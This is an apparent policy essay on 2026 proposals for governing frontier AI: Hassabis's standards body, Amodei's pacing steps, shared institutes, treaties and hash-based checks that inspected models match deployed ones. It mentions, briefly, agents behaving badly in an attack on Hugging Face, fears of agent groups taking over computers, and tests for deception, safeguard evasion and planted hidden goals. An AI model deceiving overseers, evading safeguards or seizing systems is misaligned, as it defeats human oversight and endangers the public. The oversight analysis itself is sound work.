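| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of frontier models from any country | Models, up to 30 days before release | The body, with US agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the companies | Small, unless the body asks for activations |
| Amodei's three steps | Frontier companies, then democratic governments, then China | Internal access, safety standards, limits on pace | Embedded evaluators at first | Depends on the evaluator | More time for research |
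| Research institute | Governments | Computing power, staff and results | Members' scientists | Members | Expensive tools for open-weight models |
| Middle-power pool | Countries such as Canada and Japan | Money, computing power and influence | Their AI institutes | Members | The same tools, and joint requests for access |
| Treaty with joint research | Governments that ratify it | Research, and evidence that they are keeping to the limits | Inspectors or an international agency | Members | Funding, and perhaps a role in deciding when to relax limits |

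### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

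Models would count as "frontier" based on a set of benchmarks, and weaker models would be exempt. Companies would volunteer their models for testing at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The companies would help design the early tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

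Foreign developers who want American customers would therefore have a reason to take part. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how the body would compel Chinese companies. The rule would be especially hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer in Beijing can publish weights on a server outside the United States.

Hassabis wants tests for hacking, biological threats, evasion of safeguards and signs of deception. For understanding a model's reasoning, he asks only for text that people can read, which concerns monitorability rather than interpretability. Thirty days would also be too short for most new research on a model's internals. But the body could run existing tools. It could also give every company the same challenge, such as finding a fault that testers had planted in a small model, and publish the results to show whose tools worked.

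The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Earlier in July, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called in the *Financial Times* for a US-led international forum.

Pachocki did not say who would enforce the standards he called for in September. Companies normally pay for their own compliance with technical standards. An interpretability standard could require a company that says a probe found nothing to report which layers it searched, which examples it used to train the probe, and how often the probe missed a known fault. Outsiders could then compare companies' claims without seeing their models' activations.

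### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of agents can behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over computers across the entire internet.

His plan brings in more participants at each step:

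1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, though he doesn't want companies to stop training models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for this purpose. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the uses he suggests for the extra time. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside models.

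A slower pace would help because interpretability researchers have to redo much of their work for each new model. If they need four months to build tools for a model and its developer replaces it after six, they have two months to use the tools. If the developer waited a year, they would have eight. But companies could spend the extra time on something else, and the three steps don't prevent that.

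The third step has four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The first is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, followed by tests before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems build better AI systems), and finally a full pause. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

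He compares the speed limit to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The AI writer Nathan Lambert raises a related objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

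Sinha also discusses the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which seems a better guide. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but did not cover underground tests, which other countries could not detect that way. An AI agreement could likewise start with models that companies have already announced.

Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead over China while seeking China's cooperation. The Chinese government would be hard to persuade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

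Sinha cites a model, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. In one version, the leading country pauses but the trailing country keeps racing. He says the trailing country stops if it expects a catastrophe to harm it more, but not if it gets fewer chips.

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, suggests that either evidence of risk or chip controls could persuade a trailing country not to race. Suppose the country has a 40% chance of overtaking a leader that pauses, and winning is worth 100, so its expected gain is 40. If it sees a 15% risk of losing control of its AI, and that would mean a loss of 200, its expected loss is 30, so it races. Evidence that models hide faults might raise its estimate of the risk to 25%, which would raise the expected loss to 50, and it would stop. Chip controls that cut its chance of winning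 to 25% would also be enough, because its expected gain would fall to 25, but they would make cooperation harder. This is a good argument for showing a rival what interpretability researchers find.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing more generally. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary in Hot Air, companies would assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and the government could block either. None of the five is specifically about interpretability, although Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model.

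Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts the rules would have much force. He says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another "for real". A legal duty to examine models' internals could fail in the same way, because a company could train a weak probe, find nothing and report that it had complied.

### An institute, a pool of countries or a treaty

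Supporters of a shared research institute often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Members would pay for a large computing cluster, and their scientists would use it and publish the results.

The institute could do interpretability work that universities can't afford. For example, it could train sparse autoencoders for the large Qwen model that Alibaba's tools don't cover, and let researchers everywhere download them.

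An international AI institute couldn't study Claude or GPT-6 Astra unless the developers agreed or a government compelled them. CERN avoids this problem because it builds its own colliders. An AI institute could train its own frontier model, but that would cost far more and add another competitor to the race.

Even without such a model, the institute might speed up AI development, because scientists could use the cluster to make existing models more capable. Members could approve each project in advance, but that wouldn't stop a developer from using the institute's published methods to train a better model.

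Middle powers, meaning countries with good researchers but no leading AI company, could pool resources without waiting for the United States or China. If ten governments each contributed £15 million, the amount Britain's Alignment Project started with, they would have £150 million. They would also have more influence. A company might ignore Canada's request to run a probe on its model, but ten countries could make the same request a condition of government contracts. The company might respond by selling its newest models elsewhere, so this would work best if the countries were valuable customers.

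Some draft treaties combine limits on training with joint safety research. Interpretability could help members decide when to relax the limits. For instance, they might allow larger models once researchers could reliably find hidden goals that testers had planted. Current methods cannot prove that a model has no hidden goals, so if members required such proof, the limits might last indefinitely. But if the test were too easy, countries eager to resume training could pass it without learning much about their models.

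### Is the model on sale the one inspectors tested?

All these proposals would need some form of verification. One fairly simple claim to check is that a company is selling the same model that inspectors tested. Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code.

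1. Before the test, the company calculates a hash of the weights and another of the software that runs them, including filters and hidden instructions. It gives the codes to the inspectors.
2. The inspectors confirm that the test server has loaded those exact files. They can watch the staff do it, or rely on a security chip that calculates the codes and signs them with a key that the company can't copy.
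3. They run their tests and record the results with the codes.
4. After the release, they choose servers at random and repeat step 2.
5. If a code doesn't match, the company explains what it changed, and the inspectors decide whether to test the model again.

The weights stay secret throughout. The inspectors can keep their test questions secret too, but only if the company that owns the server can't see what it is computing, for example because the computation runs in a secure enclave.

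If a fraction *p* of the servers runs a different model, *n* random checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of servers run a different model, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it. The chance falls below 1% if only one server in 10,000 runs one, perhaps for a single customer.

Matching hash codes prove that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the difference matters. Companies often update their models or run compressed copies to save money, and each version has a different code even if it behaves almost the same. Inspectors would also have to trust the security chip, and China and the United States are each unlikely to trust the other's. The codes can't reveal models that a company never declared, so finding those would require other evidence, such as records of chips and electricity use or reports from employees.

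Identifying the exact model matters even more for interpretability than for behavioural tests, because a little more training could make a probe unreliable. If the hash of the model's weights has changed, inspectors know to test the probe again. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the probe measures deception or that the company reported its scores honestly. A zero-knowledge proof might eventually show that the company ran the right probe on the right weights.

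### FINRA, ITER and the Open Skies Treaty

FINRA shows that an industry can pay for its own supervisor. Most firms that trade shares for the public have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. But FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can act against one without risking much of its funding. If five AI companies shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide 20% of the budget. A compulsory fee would help, because no company could then threaten to withhold its share. FINRA also has established rules for judging a broker's records, whereas researchers still disagree about how to judge an interpretability result.

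ITER, the fusion project in France, shows that rivals can share costs and results. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU contributes about 45% of the cost and the others about 9% each, mostly as parts instead of money. Each member's companies learn from the work, but parts from many countries have to fit together, and the project is years late.

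An AI institute could start sooner than ITER because it could buy most of its equipment ready-made, but it would have more trouble with secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI already make money from the models the institute would most want to study, while ITER's members have no commercial fusion power stations to protect.

The Open Skies Treaty is the closest precedent for limiting what inspectors see. Its members agreed that cameras could show details down to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Countries could similarly agree that an inspector may see one score per prompt but not a whole layer of activations. The comparison fails because a single score can't show anything unexpected, unlike a blurred photograph, which can still show an unexpected building. The treaty also depended on its members staying, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

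### Who would control the new bodies?

Critics fear that the companies under supervision would end up in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving so much power to the head of a company that is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

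METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties don't show that it has been lenient with Anthropic. The ties would matter less if companies and governments had more qualified evaluators to choose from.

Sinha raises the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to take over their own regulation and run it for their benefit. But he also points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which would be odd if the company controlled the government. This is only weak reassurance, because the Pentagon would not necessarily run an AI regulator.

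Leading companies could also write interpretability standards around their own tools. A rule requiring circuit tracing would favor Anthropic, which developed the current method, over a start-up. Regulators could avoid this by specifying which planted faults a company must be able to find and letting it choose how to find them.

International bodies can also be slow. The Open Skies Treaty took almost ten years to come into force after countries signed it in 1992. Hassabis wants to update his tests about every three months, which a technical board could do far more easily than a meeting of governments. A treaty could require testing and leave the choice of tests to scientists.

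Smaller countries may have little say in either case. Sinha notes that Amodei's measures for slowing China would also slow countries such as India. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Such an organisation would be fairer than an American body whose decisions others had to accept, but agreement would be harder and more people would have access to dangerous findings.

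### What had changed by December 2026

Hassabis hoped to have his standards body running before the end of the year. The Trump administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stopped. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the same delay on 28 August.

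Sinha says the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped the plan by calling Trump. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) supports only part of this. It reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had apparently called Trump about a proposed regulator. As the title suggests, the government did not plan to run either version of the regulator itself.

The administration chose voluntary measures instead. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. Another executive order and the White House Accord followed on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies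 over regulating them.

The separate standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning had not publicly launched by early December. Amodei welcomed the new US-China channel for reporting incidents.

Anthropic has done the most to put Amodei's plan into practice. It has admitted embedded evaluators and delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but the public can't tell how much of that time was spent on interpretability.
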